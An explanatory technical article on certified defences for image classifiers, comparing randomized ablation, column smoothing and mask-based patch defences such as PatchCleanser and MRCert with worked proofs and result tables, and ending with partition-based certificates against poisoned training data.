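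This harder proof gives slightly larger guarantees for the same vote. Chen and colleagues proved, for text, that random replacement certifies at least as many changes as masking when both alter each token with the same probability and have the same smoothed score. This assumes that random replacement leaves the true token at least as likely as any other. The difference shrinks as the number of possible values grows, and is small for pixel values. If a tenth of the values stay visible, ablation needs more than 60% of the vote to certify one change, while random replacement needs 59.6%.

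Ablation must therefore give larger certificates because the base classifier votes correctly more often when its input shows which pixels are real. Levine and Feizi estimated how much this helps by calculating how many bits of information each kind of view carries about the original image. They assumed an ImageNet-sized image with 150,528 channel values of 8 bits each, uniformly distributed and independent of one another. They then set both methods so that each could certify one change with 59.6% of the vote. At that setting, ablation can keep 14,521 values at their full 8 bits, so a view carries 116,168 bits.

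Random replacement keeps about 15,053 values, slightly more than ablation, but mixes them with noise. Each value has a 10% chance of being real, and the uncertainty about whether it is real amounts to 0.47 bits. If the real values were marked, the network would receive an average of 0.8 bits per value. Because they are not, it receives only 0.34 bits. Over the whole image this comes to about 50,590 bits, less than half of what ablation provides.

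As Levine and Feizi acknowledge, the assumption of independent values is wrong for photographs. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so 14,521 real values carry far fewer than 116,168 bits of new information, and a network can often spot a random value because it doesn't match its surroundings. The calculation is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. The experiment with average grey supports the same explanation, because a fill colour that the network could recognise as a blank worked almost as well as a special code.

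The medians also differ partly because the proof for random replacement underestimates robustness. Lee and colleagues checked every attack on one or two pixels of their black-and-white MNIST images. Their classifier withstood all two-pixel attacks on 92.6% of the images, but the certificate guaranteed this for only 77.4%.

### Later certificates for sparse attacks

The medians of 8, 7 and 16 pixels date from 2019, and other researchers have since improved on them for the smaller datasets. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) kept the classifier and changed the certificate. They calculated a separate bound for the runner-up's share, applied the gap test, and rounded each bound to a whole number of views. They also proved that no better certificate is possible without further assumptions about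 the base classifier. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured both versions and found that the new certificate raised the median from 8 to 10 pixels on MNIST and from 7 to 10 on CIFAR-10.

Most of these gains probably come from using the gap test instead of the majority test. Jia and colleagues attribute their advantage over the earlier gap certificate to rounding, but an MNIST image with 25 visible pixels has about 10⁴⁷ views, so rounding to a whole number of them changes a vote share by a negligible amount. The gap test would also explain why the improved version worked best with only 25 visible pixels on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10, where the base classifier makes many errors but spreads them over several classes. Showing so few pixels lowered accuracy to 93.1% on MNIST and 64.7% on CIFAR-10.

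Other methods don't use sampling. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) derives an exact certificate against sparse attacks. The method needs far fewer runs of the network than randomized ablation, but its certificates are somewhat smaller, particularly on ImageNet. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, which partitions the pixels, certified a median of 12 changed pixels on MNIST.

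*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) reached 13 on MNIST without a vote. Its classifier learns a set of boxes, each with a label and an allowed range of values for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their allowed range, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most one, so the label cannot change if the number of changed pixels is less than half the difference between the distances to the nearest box and to the nearest box with another label. Pal and colleagues found such boxes hard to learn for anything more complicated than MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images.

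Another approach is to verify the network itself. *FocusBranch* (2026) does this with a branch-and-bound search, which divides the possible attacks into groups and tries to rule out whole groups at once.

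## How does derandomized smoothing certify against a patch?

A patch is a special case of a sparse attack, so one could defend against a 5 × 5 patch by running randomized ablation unchanged and requiring a certificate that covers changes to any 25 pixels. Levine and Feizi tried this, and it worked badly. On MNIST, the best setting showed only five pixels per view and certified 7.6% of images, with 32.4% clean accuracy. With 25 visible pixels, clean accuracy was 93.2%, but no images were certified. On CIFAR-10, the best setting certified 13.3% of images, and settings with 50 or more visible pixels certified none.

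Randomly placed pixels are spread over the whole image, so at least one often lands in the patch. On MNIST, a 5 × 5 patch affects 15% of the views that show five pixels and 56% of those that show 25. Certification is impossible when the patch affects more than 50% of views, and views with few enough pixels to stay well below that limit show too little of the digit.

Derandomized smoothing keeps the visible pixels together so that a patch affects fewer views. In the earlier 8 × 8 example, a 3 × 3 patch affects 46.3% of views made of four scattered pixels but only 25% of views made of one 2 × 2 block, because the block overlaps the patch in 16 of its 64 possible positions.

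The advantage of a block over scattered pixels grows with the size of the view. For *k* scattered pixels in an *h* × *w* image, the share of affected views is roughly the visible area times the patch area, divided by the image area, or *k* × *m*²/(*hw*), when this is small. For a square block of *k* pixels, the share is always less than four times the larger of the visible and patch areas, divided by *hw*. On CIFAR-10, a 5 × 5 patch affects 46.5% of views made of 25 scattered pixels but only 7.9% of views made of one 5 × 5 block.

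### Counting the affected blocks and columns

In February 2020 Levine and Feizi proposed two kinds of view built on this idea. Block smoothing keeps one square of *s* × *s* pixels and hides the rest of the image. Band smoothing keeps *s* adjacent columns or rows. They found columns worked best, and most of their results use them.

Suppose a patch occupies columns 11 to 15 and each view is a band four columns wide. The first band to overlap the patch starts at column 8 and ends at column 11, and the last starts at column 15, so the patch affects eight bands. In general, a patch *m* columns wide affects *m* + *s* − 1 bands of width *s*, because *m* bands start within the patch and another *s* − 1 start to its left but still reach it.

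A patch affects a block when the two overlap both horizontally and vertically. The block has *m* + *s* − 1 horizontal positions that overlap the patch and the same number of vertical ones, so a patch affects (*m* + *s* − 1)² blocks.

Bands and blocks that run off one edge of the image continue at the opposite edge. This gives *w* bands and *h* × *w* blocks, and every pixel appears in the same number of views. The proof would work without the wrap-around, but a patch near the centre would affect a larger share of the bands. In a CIFAR-10 image, only 29 bands of width four fit entirely inside the image, so the patch would affect 8 of 29 instead of 8 of 32.

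The two theorems follow from these counts and the vote-counting argument. For column smoothing, if the winning class leads every other class by more than 2(*m* + *s* − 1) votes, the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every image that differs from the given one only inside an *m* × *m* square, wherever the square lies. For block smoothing, the lead must exceed 2(*m* + *s* − 1)². In both cases, a lead of exactly this size is enough if the winner would also win the resulting tie. The theorems hold for any image and any base classifier. One NeurIPS reviewer of Levine and Feizi's paper called the theorems "simple counting arguments", and another thought the simplicity might be an advantage.

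On CIFAR-10, with a 5 × 5 patch and bands four columns wide, the patch affects 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 bands. The winner therefore needs a lead of 16 votes, or 17 if the tie-break favours the rival. Suppose 24 bands yield "cat" and 8 yield "dog". The worst possible patch turns eight "cat" votes into "dog" votes, leaving a tie at 16. Ties go to the class with the lower number, and CIFAR-10 numbers cats 3 and dogs 5, so "cat" wins and the image is certified. If "dog" had led by 24 to 8, it would have lost the tie, so it would have needed 25 votes to 7 for a certificate.

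A class can also be certified with fewer votes if the other votes are split among several classes. Twenty votes for "cat" and four each for "dog", "deer" and "frog" give the same lead of 16. The majority test would require more than 24 votes for "cat", so it would not certify this image.

The same 32 votes determine which patch sizes can be certified, without retraining. With bands of width four, a lead of 20 votes is enough to tolerate ten affected bands, which corresponds to a 7 × 7 patch, or 6 × 6 if the winner would lose a tie. A unanimous vote certifies at most a 13 × 13 patch.

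With column smoothing, the number of bands a patch can touch depends on its width, not its height. A certificate against 5 × 5 patches therefore also covers a vertical strip five pixels wide that runs the full height of the image, or 160 pixels in total on CIFAR-10. Horizontal lines are much harder to certify against. A line one pixel high and 25 long has the same area as the 5 × 5 square but touches 28 of the 32 bands, so no vote can certify against it. The interval-bound method of Chiang and colleagues does not have this weakness. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained for 5 × 5 squares, certified only about one percentage point fewer images against 25-pixel lines than against squares.

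The theorem also holds if an attacker can choose the worst eight bands anywhere in the image. A real patch affects eight neighbouring bands, and later certificates use this restriction.

### Letting a view abstain

A narrow band may contain nothing useful. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so the bands near the left and right edges are usually black. A deterministic classifier that has to choose a digit for every band chooses the same one for every identical blank band. These votes accumulate on one arbitrary digit instead of spreading out as ordinary errors would, and that digit may become the runner-up or even the winner.

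Levine and Feizi solve this with a confidence threshold, θ. The base classifier gives each class a score and votes for every class whose score is above θ, rather than only for the class with the highest score. With θ = 0.3, a view might vote for "cat" alone, for both "cat" and "dog", or for no class. Because the scores for one view add up to 1, at most three classes can pass this threshold.

The certificate needs no change, because each view still adds at most one vote to any given class.

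The threshold would be hard to use with sampled views. The majority test assumes that a rival's share of the vote is at most what the winner did not get, which can fail if one view can vote for two classes. The test still holds when views abstain, but it counts each abstention as a vote for the rival. The gap test avoids both problems, but with samples it needs a separate bound for every class. A classifier that evaluates every view has exact vote counts, so it can use whatever voting rule works best.

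On MNIST, with bands two columns wide, the threshold raised clean accuracy from 73% to 97% and certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches from 19% to 53%. On CIFAR-10, where few bands are blank, it raised certified accuracy on the validation images only from 57.4% to 58.1%. On ImageNet, the threshold was mainly meant to allow several votes per view, because with 1,000 classes the right one may rarely have the highest score in a narrow band but may often be among the top few. Levine and Feizi tried four thresholds on ImageNet. The best, 0.2, certified 14.5% of validation images against 42 × 42 patches, compared with 12.0% for 0.1 and 12.3% for 0.4.

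The smallest blocks on MNIST show that a classifier can be useless even when all its correct predictions are certified. With blocks of 3 × 3 pixels or smaller and no threshold, clean accuracy and certified accuracy were both 11.35%, the share of 1s in the test set. The network had evidently learned to answer "1" for every block, so no patch could change the prediction. With a threshold, no class scored high enough to get any votes, and the tie-break returned the digit 0. The classifier was then right on the 9.80% of images that show a 0, but none of its predictions were certified.

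### Columns, blocks and combinations

On CIFAR-10, bands four columns wide can be compared fairly with blocks of 12 × 12 pixels, because a 5 × 5 patch affects exactly a quarter of the views with either. Without a threshold, the blocks had higher clean accuracy, 86.4% against 83.7%, but lower certified accuracy, 56.1% against 57.4%. On MNIST the difference in certified accuracy was much larger, with about 53% for columns and 44% for blocks, even though the best columns showed 56 pixels and the best blocks 64. A column probably includes part of the object more often than a block does, because it spans the full height of the image, while a block can lie entirely in a corner.

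Direction matters too. On MNIST, rows certified only 45.3%.

Levine and Feizi also tested views made of several separate pieces, which might give the network a better idea of the whole image. On MNIST, two separate columns one pixel wide show as many pixels as one column two pixels wide, and clean accuracy was almost the same, at about 96.5%. But a patch affects 33% of the possible pairs and only 21% of the single bands, and certified accuracy was 39.2% for the pairs, compared with 53.2% for the single bands. With three separate columns, the patch affects 46% of views, and certified accuracy fell to 9.4%. Pairs of small blocks did better. Two 4 × 4 blocks reached a certified accuracy of 43.4%, nearly as high as the best single block, which showed twice as many pixels.

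### Results in 2020

The table compares the most robust column-smoothing models with the most robust interval-bound networks of Chiang and colleagues.

| Dataset and patch | Interval bounds, certified | Interval bounds, clean | Column smoothing, certified | Column smoothing, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 5 | 60.4% | 92.0% | about 53% | about 97% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 × 5 | 30.3% | 47.8% | 57.6% | 83.8% |
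| ImageNet, 42 × 42 | No result | No result | 13.9% | 44.6% |

On CIFAR-10, column smoothing certified more images than the interval-bound network classified correctly without any attack. Part of the reason may be computing time. Chiang and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result from a larger network, which they trained on only a small selection of patch positions at each step because training on all of them would have taken almost 15 days. Column smoothing changes ordinary training only by hiding most of each image, at one random position for each batch. On MNIST, where interval bounds did better, training a model took Levine and Feizi about one hour on a graphics card, compared with 8.4 hours for the interval-bound network.

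The MNIST result fits a pattern also seen with sparse attacks. Chiang and colleagues adapted interval bounds to scattered pixels and compared them with randomized ablation. Against ten changed pixels on MNIST, interval bounds certified 86.8% of images and randomized ablation certified 29.2%. On CIFAR-10, ablation did better, certifying 45.0% compared with 25.6% for interval bounds. A small, simple network can classify digits, and intervals stay narrow in such a network. Photographs need larger networks, which ablation can use without weakening its proof because it treats the network as a black box.

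Column smoothing provided the first certificates against patches on ImageNet. Levine and Feizi used bands 25 columns wide on images 299 pixels wide, so a 42 × 42 patch affects 66 bands and a certificate requires a lead of about 132 votes. The certified accuracy of 13.9% is low, but it is about equal to the 14% that Local Gradient Smoothing retained under attack, and it covers patches at every position instead of only in the corners. However, column smoothing reduces clean accuracy.

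The 13.9% also understates what the method could do with the networks of the time. Levine and Feizi did not search for the best band width on ImageNet. They used 0.6 times the patch width, the average of the best values on MNIST (0.4) and CIFAR-10 (0.8). Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, reproduced the experiment and found that the network badly overfitted the ablated training images and that stopping training earlier helped considerably. Their ResNet-50, the same type of network, certified 18.3% of images against patches covering 2% of the pixels, compared with 14.0% for the original, and had a clean accuracy of 51.5%. Early stopping may not account for the whole improvement, because they started from a network already trained on whole images and used bands 19 columns wide. They also found that filling hidden pixels with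 zeros worked as well as marking them with a special code.

Salman and colleagues used a vision transformer as the base classifier and left the certificate unchanged, which raised certified accuracy to 38.3% and clean accuracy to 69.3%. For patches of this size, the best smoothing defences listed in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reach about 41% certified accuracy, while a masking defence reaches 53.4%.

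### How much does exact counting add?

Column smoothing differs from randomized ablation in the shape of its views and in evaluating all of them. To separate the two effects, Levine and Feizi also ran column smoothing with the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for 5 × 5 patches on validation images, without the confidence threshold.

| Band width | Affected bands, of 32 | Clean accuracy, all bands | Certified, all bands | Certified, sampled bands |
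|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 72.3% | 50.9% | 38.2% |
| 2 | 6 | 77.1% | 53.4% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 8 | 83.7% | 57.4% | 49.6% |
| 6 | 10 | 87.6% | 55.7% | 50.4% |
| 8 | 12 | 90.3% | 53.0% | 48.9% |
| 11 | 15 | 92.2% | 45.9% | 43.3% |

When each version uses its best width, exact counting certifies 57.4% and sampling certifies 50.4%. On MNIST, exact counting certifies 22.2% and sampling 16.3%, and adding the voting threshold raises the exact result to 53.2%. Most of the benefit of derandomization on MNIST therefore comes from the threshold it makes possible.

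Column smoothing certified 50.4% of CIFAR-10 images even in its sampled form, compared with 13.3% for randomized ablation, which uses scattered pixels. Most of the improvement on this dataset therefore comes from the shape of the views.

The gain from exact counting shrinks steadily as the bands get wider, from almost 13 points at width 1 to less than 3 at width 11. This supports the explanation that most of the gain comes from replacing the majority test with the gap test. With one-pixel columns, the base classifier makes many errors, spread over several classes. If the right class gets half the votes and the runner-up gets 15%, the image passes the gap test but fails the majority test, which requires 65.6%. At width 11, both tests require an almost unanimous vote, so they nearly always agree. If the gain came mainly from removing sampling error, there would be no obvious reason for it to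 depend so strongly on width.

The sampled version is also a rather artificial comparison, because there are only 32 different bands and a sample of 10,000 contains each one about 300 times. The reviewer of Levine and Feizi's paper who mentioned counting arguments called derandomization "more of a side-effect" of having so few views. That fairly describes how it arises, but derandomization still has a large effect on the results.

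The table also shows that choosing the width for certified accuracy lowers clean accuracy. Increasing the width from 4 to 8 raises clean accuracy by almost seven points and lowers certified accuracy by just over four. At width 11, the largest that allows a certificate against 5 × 5 patches, the winning class needs a lead of at least 30 votes out of 32, and nearly 46% of images still meet this requirement.

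Certification is also fast because there are so few views to run. Levine and Feizi classified and certified 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in 31 seconds on one graphics card. Doing the same with blocks took 851 seconds because each image has 1,024 of them.

Large images still take considerable time to classify, since the number of bands equals the width of the image in pixels. Salman and colleagues timed the classification of 1,024 ImageNet pictures, each 224 pixels wide. An ordinary ResNet-50 took 0.67 seconds, and column smoothing with the same network took 149.5 seconds.

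## How have later patch defences changed the method?

Column smoothing was limited in 2020 because convolutional networks classified narrow columns poorly and each ImageNet picture took more than 200 passes through the network. Some later defences changed the network but kept the vote and its certificate. Others replaced voting with methods for covering the patch itself.

### A network that skips the hidden pixels

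Each layer of a convolutional network combines only neighbouring values, so it takes many layers to combine information from distant parts of the image. When most of the image is blank, the network does most of its computation on blank areas. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into squares, usually of 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a token. Every layer then updates each token using information from all the others.

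A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so Salman and colleagues left out the tokens for squares that were completely hidden. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 196 tokens, and a column 19 pixels wide usually touches only 28 of them. Each token also carries its position in the image, and leaving out the hidden ones barely changed accuracy on the columns.

A transformer with 22 million parameters certified 31.6% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image, compared with 18.3% for a ResNet-50 of similar size on the same columns. The transformer's clean accuracy was also 12 points higher. Size does not explain the gain, because a convolutional network with 126 million parameters certified only 28.1%, while a transformer with 86 million certified 38.3%.

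Widening the columns from 19 to 37 pixels raised the larger transformer's clean accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2% and left certified accuracy almost unchanged, at 38.2%. That clean accuracy is only three points below an ordinary ResNet-50's. On CIFAR-10, however, wider columns still reduced certified accuracy considerably, as Levine and Feizi had found.

The smaller transformer classified 1,024 images in 14 seconds, less than a tenth of the time column smoothing took with a ResNet-50. Salman and colleagues saved more time by using only every tenth column, which leaves 23 votes instead of 224. The larger transformer then took 3.2 seconds, about five times as long as an ordinary ResNet-50. Its certified accuracy fell only from 38.3% to 36.9% against 2% patches. It fell more against 1% patches, from 43.8% to 36.9%, probably because a 1% patch can reach as many of the widely spaced columns as a 2%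 patch.

### Reading the image once

PatchGuard, from 2021, needs only one pass through the network. An image network computes features, which are numbers that describe the image's content at each point of a grid. A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. If receptive fields are small, a patch can reach only a few features (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, *PatchCURE*, 2023). A patch *p* pixels wide can corrupt at most (*p* + *r* − 1)/*s* features, rounded up, in each row of the grid, where *r* is the width of a receptive field and *s* is the distance between the centres of neighbouring fields, both in pixels.

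This is the earlier count of affected columns divided by the spacing. A 32-pixel patch, with receptive fields of 17 pixels spaced 8 apart, can corrupt six features in each direction, or 36 in total. The defence has to combine the features so that 36 corrupted ones cannot change the prediction. It can limit the influence of each feature, take a majority vote, or mask part of the grid, as PatchGuard does.

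In the PatchCURE tests, PatchGuard classified 177 images per second, compared with 1.5 for column smoothing. Its certified accuracy against 2% patches was 26.0%, nearly double column smoothing's 2020 result, but its clean accuracy was only 54.6%. Small receptive fields lower accuracy even without an attack because they limit the context available to the network. An undefended network with 17-pixel receptive fields classified 67.3% of ImageNet images correctly, while the ResNet-50 it is based on reached 80.1%.

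### Covering the patch

A defender who knew where the patch was could black it out and give the rest of the image to an ordinary network. Without that knowledge, the defender can try masks at many positions, arranged so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is.

If the patch is *p* pixels wide and a new mask starts every *s* pixels, the masks must be at least *p* + *s* − 1 pixels wide. A patch that starts within the first *s* pixels then ends inside the first mask, and the next mask covers patches that start later. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image, the formula in *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives 64 × 64 masks at six positions in each direction, for a total of 36 masks.

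An earlier defence called Minority Reports used a single round of masks. It accepted a label only if all masked images agreed on it, and otherwise raised an alarm. This prevents an undetected wrong label, but an attacker can set off the alarm at will and leave the user with no label. PatchCleanser adds a second round to work out which masked image to trust:

1. Run the network on the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
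2. If they disagree, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Leave it in place, add every mask in turn as a second mask, and run the network again. If the label stays the same under all the second masks, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

An image is certified if the network labels its clean version correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. With 36 masks, this means checking 666 pairs.

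Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image, and mask C covers the patch completely. With C applied, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, so the network labels it correctly, and still does so if any second mask is added. If all the first-round labels agree, they must be correct, because one of them comes from the image masked with C.

If the first-round predictions disagree, a wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks is C, which restores the correct label and breaks the agreement. Step 3 cannot return a wrong majority label either. If the majority is wrong, C is one of the minority masks, and its correct label passes the second round before the procedure reaches step 3.

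Voting can be certified only if the attack misses most of the views, but this proof needs just one masked image without the patch, even if the attacker controls all the others. The masks can therefore leave most of the picture visible. One 64 × 64 mask leaves 92% of it and two leave about 84% or more, whereas a 19-pixel column shows 8.5%. However, a vote can be certified despite many wrong labels, while PatchCleanser cannot certify an image if even one of the 666 labels is wrong. Masking works well if objects remain recognisable with a piece missing, but badly if a mask can hide the one detail that matters, such as the digits on a speed limit sign.

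Most ImageNet objects evidently remain recognizable under PatchCleanser's masks. With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.9%, less than one point below the same network without a defence, and certified 62.1% of images against patches covering 2% of the image. That certified accuracy was higher than the clean accuracy of any earlier certified defence that Xiang and colleagues compared. PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds per image, compared with 4.7 seconds for column smoothing. A version of PatchCleanser with fewer masks took 0.08 seconds and certified 44.3% of images.

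Masking can also handle shapes that defeat defences based on vertical columns, such as long horizontal strips. Six rectangles, ranging from 5 × 224 to 224 × 5 pixels, are enough to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, so the defence needs masks for only those six. On 500 ImageNet pictures, PatchCleanser certified 49.8% against all such rectangles, compared with 68.2% against 1% squares. It certified 45.8% against two 1% squares, which requires checking combinations of four masks.

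*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) kept PatchCleanser's two-mask procedure and changed how the network is trained. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extended the procedure to classifiers that give an image several labels, and still described PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for single-label classification.

### Masking features instead of pixels

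PatchCleanser has to run the whole network at least 36 times for each image. PatchCURE reduces this computation by splitting the network in two. The first part has small receptive fields and runs once. The two-mask procedure then hides groups of features instead of pixels, so only the second part has to run many times.

The position of the split determines the balance between speed and robustness. If the split comes before the first layer, PatchCURE is essentially PatchCleanser, with 61.6% certified accuracy at two images per second. If it comes after the last main layer, almost no computation has to be repeated.

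Some versions of PatchCURE reuse the vertical bands of column smoothing. In the first part of the network, tokens exchange information only within a band 16 pixels wide, so each feature depends on one band. The image has 14 such bands, and a 32-pixel patch can touch at most three of them. When the first part ends after the last main layer, this version certified 47.1% of images and had a clean accuracy of 76.3%. It classified 182 images per second, almost as many as an undefended transformer.

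That is nine points more certified accuracy than Salman and colleagues got from voting on columns of similar width. Different pretraining may account for some of the gain. Another likely reason is that voting reduces each band to a single label, while PatchCURE averages the features of all the unmasked bands before predicting a label, so weak evidence from several bands can add up.

### Who has to know the patch size?

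Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, object that both voting and masking need to know the patch size, which a real attacker would not reveal. This is a much smaller problem for voting. Column smoothing uses the patch size only in the certificate, so the same votes can be used for every size.

In a masking defence, the assumed patch size determines the masks, so changing that size changes the classifier. Salman and colleagues call PatchGuard's guarantees "brittle" for this reason. A PatchGuard model designed for one patch size has a certified accuracy of 0% against even slightly larger patches, and its published results for 1%, 2% and 3% patches come from three separate models. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to PatchCleanser, whose masks may fail to cover a patch larger than the assumed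 size.

The defender can respond by assuming a large patch. When Xiang and colleagues set PatchCleanser's masks for a patch with four times the true area, clean accuracy barely changed. Certified accuracy fell, but was still 46.1% for 64 × 64 patches and 20.5% for 112 × 112 patches, which cover a quarter of the image. The original column smoothing could certify nothing for 96 × 96 patches.

Yang and colleagues propose estimating the patch's size from the image. Their method starts with masks that cover a quarter of the image and shrinks them until no mask gives a consistent label, which places the patch size between the last two mask sizes. It assumes that the patch is no larger than a quarter of the image and that any visible pixel of the patch is enough to fool the network. An attacker can break the second assumption with a patch that works only when it is completely visible. The masks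 would then keep shrinking past the true size, and a defence that relied on the estimate would lose its guarantee.

### One round of masks: CertMask

*CertMask* tries to recover the right label with a single round of masking. It arranges the masks so that every possible patch lies under at least *k* of them, with *k* = 6 in the main experiments. If the predicted labels disagree and one class appears exactly *k* times, CertMask returns that class, assuming that those predictions come from the images in which a mask covers the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common label. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer and 2% patches, the paper reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser.

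CertMask's 75.5% is probably not comparable with the other certified accuracies. Its four theorems are about how many masks it takes to cover the patch, and do not prove that the counting rule returns the right label. The rule can fail. Suppose six masks cover the patch and restore the right label, and a seventh covers enough of the patch to do the same. The right class then appears seven times instead of six, and if all the other masked images give the same wrong label, the rule returns that label.

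Earlier defences that use one round of masks guarantee only that an attack will be detected. Xiang and colleagues measured 74.3% for this weaker guarantee on ImageNet with 2% patches, close to CertMask's 75.5%. This suggests that CertMask's figure measures how often an attack would be detected, not how often the defence would return the right label.

CertMask's speed advantage is also doubtful. Its number of network runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. But CertMask needs 1,176 masks for the 2% setting, according to its own formula. PatchCleanser usually needs little more than its first 36 runs on a clean image, and 666 to check a certificate.

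### Images that arrive with a patch

A voting certificate is still useful when a deployed classifier receives an image that already contains a patch, because it also guarantees that the original image would get the same label. PatchCleanser's certificate requires the clean image and its true label, which the user does not have. The obvious substitute is to certify an image if the network gives it the same label under every pair of masks as it does with no mask.

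In MRCert, Zhou and colleagues prove that this substitute cannot certify any successfully attacked version of a certified image. Suppose the original image met the condition and a patch then changed the network's label. The mask that covers the patch restores the original label, which differs from the label of the patched image without a mask, so the labels cannot all match.

MRCert solves this with more masks. To certify a patched image, a defence must consider every image within one further patch of it, and some of those contain two patches. MRCert therefore issues a certificate in either of two cases:

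- The unmasked image's label stays the same under every combination of three masks, as one would expect of a clean image.
- Some single mask gives a label that no three further masks can change, as one would expect if that mask covers a patch.

If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every combination of four masks, MRCert will correctly label and certify every version of it that contains one patch. Zhou and colleagues call the clean image round-trip certified.

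They tested this by attacking 500 ImageNet pictures. With 16 × 16 patches, MRCert returned a correct, certified label for 35.1% of the pictures on which the attack had fooled the undefended network, and PatchCURE did so for none. With 32 × 32 patches, the figures were 24.8% and zero. However, the extra masks reduced overall accuracy. Counting both certified and uncertified labels, 49.0% of MRCert's labels for the pictures with 32 × 32 patches were correct, compared with 62.2% of PatchCURE's.

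### Voting and masking side by side

The table gives ImageNet results for a square patch covering 2% of the image. VOT is the voting part of CrossCert, an earlier system that cross-checks two certified defences to detect attacks.

| Defence | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (vision transformer) | – | 83.7% | 0% | 192 |
| Column smoothing, 2020 | Voting | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
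| Smoothed vision transformer, 37-pixel columns | Voting | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| VOT | Voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | – |
| PatchGuard | Small receptive fields | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177 |
| PatchCleanser | Two rounds of masks | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCURE, fast, 16-pixel bands | Masked features | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182 |
| PatchCURE, most robust | Two rounds of masks | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| MRCert | Up to four masks | 81.3% | 39.5% | – |
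| *CertMask* | One round of masks | 84.5% | 75.5%, probably for detection only | – |

The speeds come from Xiang and colleagues, who ran the defences on one graphics card. They also retested PatchCleanser without the additional training images used in 2021, which is why its accuracies are slightly lower here. Their speed for the smoothed transformer may be too low. Salman and colleagues' own timing works out to about 17 images per second, and they used faster hardware, but that explains only part of the difference.

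PatchCleanser certifies about 20 points more images than the best voting defence in the table, but its certificate is for clean images with known labels. Among defences that can also certify an attacked image, the difference almost disappears, with 39.5% for MRCert and 41.2% for VOT. Round-trip certification is harder for both. For this, a voting defence needs a lead of more than four times the number of affected views, because the patch can reduce the lead by twice that number and the remainder must be large enough for a certificate. With 19-pixel columns and a 32-pixel patch, the winning class would have to lead by more than 200 of the 224 votes. VOT achieved round-trip certification for 12.1% of images and MRCert for 15.6%, compared with 30.5% and 38.7% for 16 × 16 patches. MRCert's clearest advantage is its clean accuracy, about ten points higher than VOT's at both patch sizes.

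## How does the same construction protect against poisoned training data?

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in June 2020, applies ablation to the training set instead of the image. It trains each of its *k* base classifiers on one of *k* disjoint subsets, called partitions, so a poisoned sample can change only the vote of the classifier trained on its partition.

According to Gosch and colleagues, the most effective certified defences against poisoned image data still rely on partitioning. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) presents a newer approach and uses Deep Partition Aggregation with 100 to 200 partitions as a baseline.

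### The certificate and its proof

A hash function turns each sample into a whole number, and the remainder after dividing that number by *k* determines the partition. Levine and Feizi use the sum of the image's pixel values as the hash. With 50 partitions, an image whose pixel values add up to 341,217 goes to partition 17.

The size of an attack is the number of samples in the symmetric difference between the clean training set *T* and the poisoned training set *U*, meaning the samples that are in one set but not the other. Inserting or removing a sample counts as one change. Altering a sample counts as two, because its old version is missing from *U* and its new version is missing from *T*.

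For a given test image, let *c* be the winning class and *n*(*c*) its number of votes. The certificate is

*ρ* = ⌊ ( *n*(*c*) − max [ *n*(*c*′) + *t*(*c*′) ] ) / 2 ⌋,

where the maximum is over all other classes *c*′, and *t*(*c*′) is 1 if *c*′ would win a tie against *c* and 0 if it would lose. The outer brackets mean rounding down. If *T* and *U* differ by at most *ρ* samples, the vote gives this test image the same label after training on either set.

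The proof bounds the number of partitions that differ between the two training sets. A partition can differ only if some sample in the symmetric difference hashes to it. Each such sample hashes to exactly one partition, so at most *ρ* partitions differ. At most *ρ* votes can therefore change, and by the vote-counting argument the winner's lead over any rival shrinks by at most 2*ρ*. The formula ensures that class *c* still wins after this loss.

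Suppose 50 base classifiers vote on a photograph, with 32 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and the rest scattered. "Cat" leads by 20 and would win a tie, so the certificate is 10. It covers ten inserted images, five altered ones, or a mixture such as four insertions, two removals and two alterations.

The certificate also helps against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker poisons the training data and later adds a trigger, such as a small black square, to the test image. If the image with the trigger has a large enough certificate, the classifier gives it the same label it would have given after training on clean data. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this protects the user as long as the trigger alone would not fool a classifier trained on clean data.

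### Keeping the partitions independent

The hash must depend only on the sample itself, so that an attacker cannot move clean samples between partitions. Gosch and colleagues show that it can also use data the attacker cannot change. In their graphs, the attacker cannot change the node features, so they use each node's features to assign its label to a partition.

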